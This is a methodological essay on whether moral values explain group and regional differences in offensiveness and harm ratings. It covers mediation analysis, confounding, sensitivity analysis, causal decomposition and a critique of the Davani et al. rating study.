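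Pearl (2014), in *Reply to Commentary by Imai, Keele, Tingley, and Yamamoto*, gives an even simpler case, in which Y = L and M = G + L, so group membership has no effect on Y. Yet among people with M = 0, those with G = 1 must have L = −1 and those with G = 0 must have L = 0, so the regression gives a direct effect of −1. Pearl attributes the mistake to confusing holding a variable constant with selecting people who happen to have the same value of it. If an experimenter could set everyone's M to 0 without changing L, the difference in Y between the groups would be zero, the correct direct effect.

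The same reasoning limits how wrong an estimate of the indirect effect can be. For a confounder that a person either has or lacks, *MediPFN* (2026) gives the maximum error as the product of two numbers: the most the confounder can change the outcome, and the largest difference between the groups in how common the confounder is among people with the same mediator value. Suppose having been abused online changes ratings by at most half a point, and the share of raters who were abused differs between the groups by at most 10 percentage points at any given care score. The error is then at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 points. But a researcher who did not ask about abuse does not know either number.

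### What could confound values and harm ratings?

Online abuse is a realistic candidate for a confounder. Experience of online toxicity predicted high harm ratings in *PLURIHARMS*, and it could easily change people's answers about care too, although that is less clear.

Similarly, a religious upbringing may strengthen concern for purity and separately teach people that blasphemous jokes are forbidden. Devout raters would then have high purity scores and rate such jokes as harmful, even if making a secular rater care more about purity would not change how they rate the jokes.

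Education could hide a real effect instead of creating a false one. Suppose university courses make people less concerned about purity but better at noticing stereotypes. Educated raters would then have lower purity scores and higher harm ratings, which would cancel some or all of any positive effect of purity concerns on those ratings. A finding of no mediation therefore also depends on the assumption needed for a finding of mediation.

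Language skill may affect both measurements directly. A rater with limited English might miss an insult in a comment and choose a low number, and might also misread a statement in the questionnaire. A habit of choosing high numbers is another possible confounder.

Values can also confound one another. Suppose purity and care are correlated at 0.5 within each group and have equal variances, and each additional point of purity raises ratings by 0.4, while care has no effect. A researcher who tests care alone will find a slope of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If group B scores half a point higher on care, care will appear to mediate 0.1 points of the gap. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a mediator in the analysis will very likely pick up the influence of correlated mediators left out of it, and this bias affects virtually every published mediation analysis.

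Testing all the values in one regression is better, but it solves the problem completely only if the researcher measures them without error. If 70 percent of the variance in measured purity reflects real differences, the regression with both values still gives care a slope of 0.07, because care serves as a second, indirect measure of purity.

The order of measurement matters too. Raters who have just read 40 offensive comments may answer questions about foul language differently than they would on another day. They may also want their stated values to fit the ratings they just gave. The ratings would then influence the measured values, which violates one of the two assumptions that Baron and Kenny did state. Measuring values first would prevent this, though the questionnaire could then influence the ratings by reminding people of their principles. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality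 of Observational Studies* found that 32 of 50 mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time. Even measuring values months earlier would not remove a confounder such as religion, which affects people's answers on both occasions.

### Confounders that group membership influences

Researchers can normally adjust for a confounder they have measured. This becomes difficult when group membership influences the confounder. For example, growing up in a particular region influences a person's religion.

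Suppose growing up in region B raises a person's religiosity by 0.5. Each point of religiosity raises their purity score by 1 and their harm rating by 0.2, and each point of purity raises the harm rating by another 0.4. The effect of region that runs through purity is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20. If religiosity and purity each have an unexplained variance of 1, the estimate of this effect depends on which regression is used.

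| How the analysis treats religiosity | a | b | Estimated indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Includes it in the equations for purity and ratings | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Includes it only in the equation for ratings | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Leaving religiosity out of the analysis attributes some of religion's separate effect on ratings to purity. Including it in the equations for both purity and ratings removes the whole effect of region on purity, because that effect runs through religion. The correct analysis includes religiosity only in the equation for ratings.

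That solution works because each effect in the example is the same for everyone. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2014) report in *Comment on Pearl* that the solution fails in a more realistic model studied by Imai and Yamamoto, in which the effects can vary from person to person and the effect of the mediator can depend on the treatment. Even perfect data on religion would not determine the indirect effect in that model, because Y(1, M(0)) would require a person to have region B's religiosity when giving a rating and region A's religiosity when forming their values.

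If group membership means the region where someone grew up, this problem affects almost everything a researcher might adjust for. Adult raters acquired their religion, education, language skills and experience of the internet while growing up there or later. Apart from facts about their parents, few variables are certain to have come first.

### Do weaker assumptions help?

Pearl argues that sequential ignorability is stricter than necessary. It is enough to find a set of measured variables, W, that meets four conditions:

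- Group membership does not affect any variable in W.
- Among people with the same W, and holding membership constant, nothing confounds values and ratings.
- The effect of membership on values, at each level of W, can be worked out from the data by some means.
- The joint effect of membership and values on ratings, at each level of W, can also be worked out by some means.

The last two conditions are more flexible than their counterparts in sequential ignorability. Researchers may use different variables for different confounders, and membership can remain confounded as long as its effects can be estimated another way.

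In their comment, Imai and colleagues prove that the two sets of assumptions are equivalent when the researcher randomises the first variable, but accept that they can differ in observational studies. One of Pearl's diagrams fits a study of an educational programme in which unmeasured traits of the parents influence enrolment, homework and exam results. A researcher who included the right student characteristic in each equation would get the correct answer, but including all of the characteristics in both equations would bias the estimate. Imai and colleagues reply that researchers rarely know the structure of confounding so precisely. They recommend estimating the indirect effect under several plausible structures and reporting the full range of estimates.

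Pearl agreed with most of this but objected to their advice that including irrelevant variables does no harm if the treatment and mediator are as good as random. The advice is circular, because whether the treatment and mediator are as good as random depends on which variables the analysis includes. Pearl also insisted that nobody can judge such assumptions without drawing a causal diagram.

Pearl is right that the conditions can be weaker, and a diagram would make many published claims about values easier to assess. But the difference matters little for harm ratings, because Pearl's second condition still requires measured variables that remove all confounding between values and ratings. The online abuse example has no such variables, so the weaker conditions fail there too.

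### Is the method worth using?

In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) argue that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased. They welcome experiments on mediators as an improvement, but warn that even these cannot overcome certain threats.

When effects differ between people, multiplying average effects can give the wrong indirect effect. Suppose that for half of all people, growing up in region B raises concern for purity by one point, but that concern has no effect on their ratings. For the other half, region has no effect on concern for purity, but each point of concern raises their ratings by 0.4. Separate, perfectly randomised experiments would correctly find an average effect of 0.5 for region on concern for purity and 0.2 for concern for purity on ratings. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.1, but the true indirect effect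 is zero for every person.

A later article, *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, says that psychologists have largely ignored decades of such criticism. It reports that almost every issue of leading journals in social and personality psychology includes a conventional mediation analysis, and proposes relying on experimental design instead.

Defenders of the method accept that its main assumption cannot be tested. They respond with sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Critics can then ask whether a confounder that strong is plausible, rather than object only that one might exist.

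The version by Imai and colleagues uses a single number, ρ (rho), the correlation between the error in the equation for M and the error in the equation for Y that includes M. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. Let r be the correlation between M and Y after subtracting the differences between the groups, which the researcher can calculate from the data. If group membership is unconfounded, then

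ACME = a × (s_Y/s_M) × {r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))},

where s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of Y and M within groups. The indirect effect disappears when ρ equals r.

In the online abuse example, the variance of Y within groups is 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, and the variance of M is 2. The correlation r is therefore 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. The table shows what the same dataset implies for different values of ρ.

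| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Share of the 0.3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 22% |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 10% |
| 0.28 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.40 | −0.05 | −16% |

Every row fits the data equally well. Imai and colleagues prove that without an assumption about the confounding of values, the data do not narrow the range of ρ at all, and the indirect effect could be any number, positive or negative.

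Researchers can judge whether a value of ρ is plausible by translating it into the strength of a confounder. ρ² is the product of the shares of leftover variance in M and in Y that the confounder explains. In the example, abuse explains half of the variance in care scores within groups and 16 percent of the variance in ratings, and √(0.5 × 0.16) is again 0.28. If a habit of choosing high numbers explained 20 percent of the leftover variance in both M and Y, ρ would be 0.20. That alone would reduce the apparent indirect effect from 0.10 to 0.03.

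The result for the Klan experiment was much sturdier. The estimated indirect effect would stay negative unless ρ was below −0.68, which would require a confounder that explained, for example, 68 percent of the leftover variance in both variables. The sign of ρ also matters. If conservative students cared more about public order and were more tolerant of the Klan, ideology would make ρ positive, and correcting for it would make the indirect effect more negative. In harm ratings, by contrast, online abuse and a preference for high numbers would probably both make ρ positive, and correcting for them would weaken a positive indirect effect.

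But the calculation does not address the possibility that the students' answers about tolerance influenced their stated concern for public order, because ρ represents only confounding. The researchers apparently measured that concern after the students had answered the tolerance questions, so some students may have adjusted it to fit their answers.

### What sensitivity analysis leaves out

The formula for ρ also assumes that group membership is unconfounded, which is reasonable in an experiment but not in a comparison of regions. Zhang and Ding therefore developed a "robustness value" that covers confounding of the first variable (here, group membership), the mediator and the outcome together. It is the smallest share of the variation in these variables that unmeasured confounding would need to explain to overturn the result.

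In the example, with groups of equal size, a confounder that explained about 16 percent of the variance in group membership and 16 percent of the leftover variance in care scores could account for the entire difference in care between the groups. The coefficient a and the indirect effect would then both be zero, even if care did affect ratings. A researcher who checked only ρ would miss this possibility.

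Any single number also can't show how confounding varies between people. Past abuse might confound the ratings of women but not those of men, or matter only among people with high care scores. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) notes that measures which allow for such differences are more faithful to the problem but hard to estimate and to relate to realistic confounders. Comparing a hypothetical confounder with measured ones, such as age, offers some guidance, but the most important confounder may not resemble any variable in the questionnaire.

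Most importantly for comparisons between regions, ρ represents only confounders that came before the first variable, which here is region. It does not cover religion, education or online abuse if growing up in a region influences them. Imai and Yamamoto have a separate sensitivity analysis for these confounders, which varies how much the relevant effects differ between people, but it requires the researcher to have measured the confounder. Imai and colleagues acknowledge in their comment on Pearl that no sensitivity analysis can cover every scenario.

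A small ρ is therefore more informative than a large one. If weak confounding could erase the indirect effect, the claim that values cause the gap has little support. If only very strong confounding of the kind ρ represents could erase it, the claim has passed one test, but religion or the order of the questions could still explain the result. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) is suitably cautious about analyses of sensitive attributes and does not claim to have identified their causal effects unless the assumptions can be justified.

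## Can belonging to a group be treated as a cause?

Mediation analysis relies on quantities such as M(1), the care score that a member of group A would have had as a member of group B. For a rater who grew up in Ghana, this might be the score they would have had if they had grown up in Norway. Some statisticians object that no such score exists, however many confounders the researcher measures, because the same person could not have belonged to the other group.

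### No causation without manipulation

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) is the classic statement of the objection. Holland defines a cause as something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. The experiment need not be feasible, but it must be possible to imagine each person in the study receiving either treatment. On this view, a student's schooling can cause a test result, but the student's race or gender can't, because these are attributes, and Holland argues that a person whose attributes changed would no longer be the same person. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, recounts that Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin coined the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this view.

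Holland compares three explanations of why a student did well in an exam: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. Coaching is a cause because the teacher could have withheld it. "Because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men on average. Studying is harder to classify because she chose to do it, and an experimenter who stopped her would be testing the effect of being stopped.

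Explanations of harm ratings vary in the same way. In the *D3CODE* study, the definition that half the raters saw was a treatment, while being Ghanaian is an attribute. Concern for purity is harder to classify. Holland quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who called it "epistemological nonsense" to say that one trait of a person causes another. If Kempthorne is right, a person's values can't cause their strictness as a rater.

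This seems too strict. Holland's own discussion of smoking shows that the line between attributes and causes can move. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that smoking might only be a sign of genetic differences between smokers and nonsmokers. One reply was that people who quit had lower rates of lung cancer than those who continued, which made smoking look less like a fixed attribute. People's values also change over their lives, though researchers don't usually cause the change.

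Growing up in a region is closer to a treatment than ethnicity is. Holland later described causes as experiences that people undergo, in a passage quoted in *Causes*, and a childhood in Norway is an experience. A family that emigrates with a small child comes close to an experiment on where the child grows up, but the move also changes the child's language, school, friends and perhaps religion all at once. Rating datasets also usually record where people live now or how they identify, rather than where they grew up.

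Other researchers reject the restriction altogether. *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, by the political scientist Pepinsky (2014), argues that we should be able to ask about the effect of race, and that any theory of causation that rules out the question must be mistaken. *Causal agnosticism about race* instead recommends withholding judgment, on the grounds that race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause.

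### Perceptions and components

One way to meet Holland's requirement is to study perceived membership, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose for research on discrimination in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. An experimenter can't change a patient's race, but can give doctors identical descriptions of invented patients and vary only the stated race. Studying perception also clarifies when the treatment happens. If race itself is the treatment, almost everything else about a person comes after it, so adjusting for those things may remove part of the effect. But researchers can safely adjust for a patient's earlier medical history if the treatment is the doctor learning the patient's race.

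Researchers could use this method with AI outputs by changing the user's name in a conversation. About 90 percent of people with the surname Washington are Black and 98 percent of those named Yoder are White, according to *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a lecture by Wasow and Sen (2025). If raters judged a chatbot's reply more harshly when the user was called Washington, the user's perceived race would be the cause. But this would not explain why Black and White raters disagree. That question is about the raters' own group membership, which can affect their ratings even if nobody else perceives it.

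The alternative is to divide the category into components. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race consists of many elements, some of which can be changed. They recommend two kinds of study. The first measures the effect of exposing people to a racial cue. For raters, the equivalent cue might be a question about their nationality just before they start. The second compares members of the same group who differ in a changeable element, such as raters from the same country whose schools switched to teaching in English and those whose schools did not.

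The component that matters may differ from place to place. In their lecture, Wasow and Sen cite research finding that in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone accounted for more economic variation than ethnic categories did. Ethnic categories accounted for more of it in Guatemala, where Indigenous and Mestizo identities are more evenly distributed.

Pepinsky endorses this approach but doubts that it changes race itself. In Pepinsky's view, researchers change the conditions under which people encounter and understand race. Similarly, reminding raters of their nationality is a much smaller change than having them grow up in another country. The components may also be hard to separate. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the objection that causal models need to isolate the effect of each variable, whereas race is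 embedded in a network of social factors that are hard to isolate. Religion is hard to isolate too, since converting usually means joining a different community.

Researchers can make the problem more manageable by dividing group membership into components. If values are one component, researchers can study their effect without deciding whether membership as a whole is a cause.

### Decomposing the observed gap

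VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, aim to interpret regressions that include race without imagining any change to race itself. They ask how much of a gap between two groups would remain if the groups had the same distribution of something else, such as childhood income. Only the effect of income needs a causal interpretation, because the gap itself is a fact about the two groups.

In the following invented example, the "something else" is concern for purity.

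| | Share with high purity scores | Average rating, high purity | Average rating, low purity | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Group B | 30% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.24 |

The gap is 0.36. If group A had group B's mix of values but kept its own ratings at each level of purity, its average would be 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 2.30. This would remove 0.30 of the gap and leave 0.06. If group B had group A's mix instead, its average would be 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.48, which would remove 0.24 and leave 0.12.

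The answers differ because purity matters more in group A, as in the mediation example with two levels of care. Changing the purity level of 30 percent of group A removes 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 from the gap, while changing it for 30 percent of group B removes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The remaining gap comes from the 0.2-point difference between the two groups' high-purity raters. It is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if 30 percent of each group has high purity scores, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 if 60 percent does.

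In research on inequality, the choice of which group to change is often obvious. To close a wage gap, for example, a researcher would consider improving the lower-paid group's schools, not making the higher-paid group's schools worse. With harm ratings, neither group's values are the standard for the other, so a researcher should report the results of changing each group to match the other.

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that avoids the choice by averaging. It multiplies the difference in shares by the average of 1.0 and 0.8, so the difference in values accounts for 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The other 0.09 is the 0.2-point difference between the two groups' high-purity raters multiplied by their average share, 45 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* recommends splitting a difference into parts that add up, with no interaction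 between them, because the result is easier to interpret. However, changing either group would not produce the 0.27.

A decomposition also differs from a regression that predicts individual ratings. Suppose 45 percent of each group had high purity scores. Purity would still predict individual ratings well, but differences in purity would account for none of the gap between the groups.

### When does a decomposition become causal?

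Kitagawa's calculation is descriptive. It uses only shares and averages, so it would give the same result whether or not purity affected ratings. The Oaxaca-Blinder method is also descriptive. Economists use it to split wage gaps into "explained" and "unexplained" parts, with a separate regression for each group. In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) call it highly questionable to interpret the explained part as the effect of an intervention without accounting for confounders of the trait.

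Suppose religious teaching makes people in group A both more concerned about purity and stricter about crude jokes. The table divides the same group A by whether raters are devout.

| Raters in group A | Share of the group | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| High purity, devout | 48% | 3.2 |
| High purity, not devout | 12% | 2.2 |
| Low purity, devout | 8% | 2.8 |
| Low purity, not devout | 32% | 1.8 |

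High-purity raters still average 3.0 and low-purity raters 2.0. But among equally devout people, high-purity and low-purity raters differ by only 0.4 points. Most of the 1.0-point difference arises because high-purity raters are more likely to be devout.

Jackson and VanderWeele give a formula that adjusts for such a confounder. Let Y be the rating, m the level of purity and x whether the rater is devout. If group A had group B's distribution of purity, the remaining gap would be

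Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | A, x, m] × P(m | B) × P(x | A) − E[Y | B].

The first factor is group A's average rating in each row of the table. The second is the share of group B at each level of purity, and the third is the share of group A that is devout and the share that is not. In the example, 56 percent of group A is devout. With group B's values, the devout members of group A would average 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.7 × 2.8 = 2.92, and the others would average 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.92. Group A's overall average would be 0.56 × 2.92 + 0.44 × 1.92 = 2.48. The remaining gap would be 2.48 − 2.24 = 0.24, so equal values would reduce the gap by 0.12 rather than 0.30.

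The formula keeps the association between group and religion as it is, because P(x | A) is group A's actual share of devout people. It therefore doesn't matter whether people are devout because of where they grew up. This is an advantage over mediation analysis, which has trouble with confounders that group membership influences.

The method still requires positivity and the part of sequential ignorability about values, but not the part about membership. Online abuse or a habit of choosing high numbers could therefore make the answer wrong. Purity also must not influence how devout people are, because adjusting for religion would then remove part of purity's effect.

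### An example from wages

Jackson and VanderWeele apply their method to the wages of Black and White men in the United States who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. By 2006, the gap in the logarithm of hourly wages was −0.41, so Black men earned roughly a third less. The economist Roland Fryer had found that controlling for scores on a test taken in youth reduced the gap by 72 percent, but he had not adjusted for childhood circumstances such as household income and the mother's education. Jackson and VanderWeele compare four hypothetical interventions.

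| What becomes equal | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with similar childhoods | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The second row corresponds to mediation analysis. Its 65 percent reduction applies to the gap of 0.30 among men with similar childhoods, not to the full gap of 0.41. Similarly, a mediation analysis of harm ratings that adjusts for religion can explain only the gap between equally religious raters, which may be much smaller or larger than the gap that prompted the study.

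The last row gives the estimate relevant to Fryer's question. It removes all differences in test scores, including those that come from unequal childhoods, but leaves the other effects of childhood on wages. The remaining gap is −0.14 with a standard error of 0.10, so it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to slightly above zero.

How much a gap shrinks depends heavily on which trait is equalised. When Jackson and VanderWeele equalised years of education instead of test scores, the wage gap fell by only 27 percent. A researcher who reports that changing "education" or "values" would close a gap therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

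### Who holds the values can matter too

Equalising a trait at random also changes which members of a group have it. Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, separate this from the difference in how common the trait is. They divide a gap into four parts:

- Baseline: the gap that would exist if nobody had the trait.
- Prevalence: the difference in how common the trait is, multiplied by its average effect in one group.
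- Effect: the difference in the trait's average effect, multiplied by its share in the other group.
- Selection: the difference in how strongly the trait is concentrated among the people it affects most.

In the first example, suppose that purity is unconfounded within each group. If group B receives group A's mix of values, the baseline is 0, prevalence contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, effect contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and selection contributes nothing. The baseline and effect depend on which level of purity we call the trait. If we choose low purity instead of high, prevalence still contributes 0.24, but the baseline becomes 0.20 and the effect part becomes −0.08. The baseline therefore doesn't measure how much the groups would disagree "without values".

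Selection can produce a gap even if values are equally common in both groups and have the same average effect. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have high purity scores, and high purity would raise half the people's ratings by one point and leave the rest unchanged. In the first group, the people with high purity are exactly those whose ratings it affects, so purity raises the group's average by 0.5. In the second group, high purity is spread at random and raises the average by 0.25, so selection alone produces a gap of 0.25.

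Jackson and VanderWeele's method would give the first group random draws from the second group's purity scores. The gap would disappear, even though 50 percent of each group would still have high purity. Yu and Elwert criticise the method for mixing these two mechanisms. Their objection is fair if the aim is to explain the gap, but the calculation still correctly predicts the result of the intervention it describes.

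Yu and Elwert's decomposition also assumes that the trait's effect is unconfounded. If this assumption is not credible, they suggest a sensitivity analysis or a purely descriptive interpretation. The descriptive interpretation is safer for most existing rating data. It would let a company report that differences in purity scores statistically account for 0.24 to 0.30 of a 0.36-point gap, without predicting what would happen if anyone's values changed.

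### What would it mean to change a user's values?

If researchers stop estimating the effect of membership and estimate the effect of values instead, they face Holland's problem again with values. The formula describes giving people different levels of purity, but a purity score could fall in many ways. Someone might stop minding foul language, or become less concerned about chastity. Both changes could lower the score by the same amount, but only the first would be likely to change their ratings of swearing. "The effect of purity" is therefore vague until the researcher describes how purity would change.

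Test scores are a natural target for policy because governments run schools and most people want children to learn more. Jackson and VanderWeele mention measures such as making school funding less dependent on local property taxes. An AI developer has no comparable way to change its users' moral values. A chatbot could try to persuade users that swearing is harmless, but making ratings agree would be a poor reason to influence what people care about.

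A developer can, however, change who rates its outputs. If it selected raters so that only 30 percent of its group A panel had high purity scores, the panel's average would fall from 2.60 to 2.30. The descriptive decomposition is enough to predict this, even if values don't affect ratings, as long as the selected raters are typical of group A members with their level of purity. But the users in group A would be just as strict as before, and the smaller gap in the developer's data would hide their disagreement with group B.

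The developer can also change the outputs. If raters with high purity scores object mainly to swearing, a model that swears less might narrow the gap without changing anyone's values. To estimate that effect, the developer would have to show the same kinds of people responses with and without the swearing. The figures 0.30, 0.24 and 0.12 don't measure it, because they describe different people rating the same responses.

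## Do moral values explain why world regions rate offensiveness differently?

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani and colleagues collected offensiveness ratings and moral questionnaires from the same people in eight world regions. They concluded that differences in concern for care and purity mediate the regional differences in ratings. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that people within a country who report more concern for care or purity give slightly higher ratings, though the study can't establish why.

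### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, with at least 500 people and two to four countries per region. All of them reported being highly proficient in English. Each person rated 40 English comments, including the five control questions, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and then filled in the MFQ-2.

The 4,554 comments came from two collections published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion. The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them. Another 40 percent mention gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10 percent express moral sentiments. People wrote these comments, so the results apply to AI outputs only if raters judge human and AI text alike.

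Three people from every region rated each set of 35 comments, so differences between the comments can't explain the regional gaps.

### How far apart are the regions?

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) released the ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the two highest and two lowest regional averages.

| Region | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | 1.19 | 1.48 |
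| Latin America | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| Chinese cultural sphere | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Oceania | 0.80 | 1.19 |

The widest gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. These differences persisted when the researchers adjusted separately for age, gender and socioeconomic status.

Region accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variance in ratings and country for 2.9 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for differences between individuals. Because countries vary more than regions, a region's average depends heavily on which countries represent it. Averaging over two to four countries leaves about 40 percent of the variance between countries, or 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.2 percent of the total, which is more than the 0.7 percent that region accounts for.

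China's raters, for example, averaged below 0.6, so the raters from Japan, South Korea and Vietnam must have averaged about 0.9 or more, which is higher than Oceania. With China included, raters in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower ratings, but the association wasn't significant (p = .18). When the researchers left China out, the association became 60 percent larger and significant (p = .005).

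The researchers varied only whether raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language, which mentioned profanity and hurtful words meant to insult someone. Half the raters saw it, but the researchers don't say whether they chose that half at random. The regions differed significantly in both halves, so the lack of a shared definition can't be the whole explanation.

Davani and colleagues also report that the definition reduced the regional differences. Their evidence is that the F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the noise in the data, was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it. Two halves of this sample could easily differ by that much by chance. The definition also covered only the top of the scale, and the regional averages were all near the bottom, so raters may still have had different ideas of what "slightly offensive" means.

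### One mediation estimate for eight regions

Davani and colleagues tested whether values explain the regional differences by averaging each person's ratings and running a separate mediation analysis for each of the six moral foundations. The average causal mediation effect (ACME) was significant for care, at −0.034 (p < .001), and for purity, at −0.007 (p = .004). Both would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests.

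An average causal mediation effect (ACME) compares two conditions, such as growing up in one region or another. Eight regions form 28 pairs, and each pair has its own ACME. Davani and colleagues report only one ACME for each moral foundation and don't state which comparison it describes. It may compare two particular regions, or it may come from numbering the regions from 1 to 8 and treating the number as a quantity, in which case the result would depend on the order of the list.

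The indirect effect is the difference in average care scores between two regions multiplied by the slope relating care to ratings. It can therefore be negative even though people with higher care scores generally gave higher ratings. In another analysis, the researchers found a slope of 0.14 within countries. With that slope, an effect of −0.034 would mean that the average care score was about 0.24 points lower in one region than in the other. Swapping the two regions would change the effect to +0.034, so the negative sign is not evidence that caring makes people lenient. Interpreting the sign requires knowing which region's score was subtracted from the other's.

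The share of the gap that care explains also depends on which regions are compared. Care would account for about 9 percent of the 0.39-point gap between Arab countries and Oceania, but more than half of the 0.06-point gap between Arab countries and Latin America.

A single estimate also hides regional differences in the slopes. Higher care and purity scores were associated with higher ratings in seven regions, most strongly in Arab countries, but with lower ratings in the Chinese cultural sphere. Suppose the average care score is 0.2 points higher in Arab countries than in the Chinese cultural sphere, and the slopes are 0.3 and −0.1 respectively. The indirect effect is then +0.06 with the Arab slope and −0.02 with the Chinese slope, so its sign depends on which region's slope the researcher uses.

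Davani and colleagues attribute the reversed slope to the unusual data from China. They repeated the mediation analysis without China and found larger effects, −0.043 for care and −0.015 for purity, both with p < .001, so the mediation result doesn't depend on China. The reversal may also reflect differences between China and its neighbours, rather than a link between caring and leniency within any one country.

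### Do values matter more than where people live?

In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Davani and colleagues wrote that care and purity drive the differences between regions. In the abstract of the published version, they wrote instead that moral values play "a far more important role" in perceptions of offensiveness than geo-cultural distinctions do.

The 39.5 percent of the variance that lies between individuals only weakly supports this claim, because it includes every stable difference in how strictly people rated, whether the difference came from their values, their experience of abuse or their habits in using the scale.

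As a rough estimate, care accounts for about 0.5 to 1 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 3.6 percent for country and region together. This estimate uses the slope of 0.14 and assumes that care scores within countries have a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1 point, which is plausible for a scale from 1 to 5. All six foundations combined might account for more, but Davani and colleagues don't report that figure.

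The slopes are also too shallow to explain much of the widest gap. At 0.14 rating points per point of care, two regions' average care scores would have to differ by 2.8 points to produce the gap of 0.39. Most people in the study scored high on care, so a difference that large is very unlikely. For purity, the slope within countries was 0.05. Even if everyone in one region scored 5 on purity and everyone in another scored 1, the resulting gap would be only 0.2 points. Errors in measuring values could make the true slopes somewhat steeper, and the slopes in some regions may be steeper than average, but they would have to be far steeper to explain most of the gap.

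Davani and colleagues also estimated how ratings were related to the average values of each country and to individuals' deviations from that average.

| Foundation | Country's average | Individual's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (p = .087) | 0.14 (p < .001) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p = .530) | 0.05 (p < .001) |

They conclude that individual values have more impact than country-level values, because only the individual coefficients are significant. But the country coefficient for care is almost twice as large as the individual one, and the two coefficients for purity are the same. The p-values differ mainly because the study had thousands of individuals and only 21 countries. For care, p = .087 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.58, so the country-level relation could be absent or four times as strong as the individual-level one.

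The meaning of 0.27 also depends on how the researchers specified the regression, and their description is ambiguous. If they entered the country's average care score and each person's deviation from it, 0.27 is the slope between countries. If they entered the country's average and each person's full care score, as one sentence in the paper suggests, 0.27 is the contextual effect (the slope between countries minus the slope within them), and the slope between countries is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. Neither case provides evidence that a country's values matter less than an individual's.

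In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues also compared values with regions using six clusters of raters, which an algorithm had grouped by their moral values. If values mattered far more than region, raters in the same moral cluster should agree with one another especially well, and better than raters from the same region do.

The results are mostly evidence against moral values as the explanation, and Davani and colleagues write that the regions are generally more distinct than the moral clusters. They calculated a group association index, which is above 1 when members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. Six of the eight regions scored significantly above 1, or three after a correction for multiple tests. The highest were Sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36, and North America, at 1.31. Only one of the six moral clusters scored significantly above 1. Its members had low purity scores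 and moderate scores on everything else, and its index of 1.46 was the highest of any group. The cluster that agreed least with the moral statements had an index of 0.75, so its members agreed less with one another than with outsiders.

This comparison isn't decisive either. The index depends more on whether people rank comments similarly than on whether they are equally strict, and sharing a moral profile may affect strictness more. The clusters also depend on the algorithm, and choosing a different number of them could have changed the results. Still, no cluster coincided with a region. This supports Davani and colleagues' more modest point, in both papers, that people from the same region can hold quite different values, so region is a poor substitute for measuring them.

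### What else could connect values with ratings?

The positive slope within countries is the study's most solid result about values, because it can't come from anything that affects everyone in a country equally, such as its laws or a national habit of choosing low numbers. But other differences between people in the same country could produce it, and Davani and colleagues don't report adjusting the mediation analysis for any of them.

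Raters answered the moral questionnaire only after judging 40 comments, many of which they may have found upsetting, so the rating task may have influenced their measured values.

The result for care could also reflect the influence of another value. Davani and colleagues tested each moral foundation separately because they regarded each person's score on a foundation as "an independent score". The scores come from separate questions, but they are not statistically independent. In the cluster analysis, one large group agreed strongly with all six foundations and another agreed weakly with most of them. An analysis of care alone will therefore include some of the influence of purity or loyalty, and the separate estimates can't be added together.

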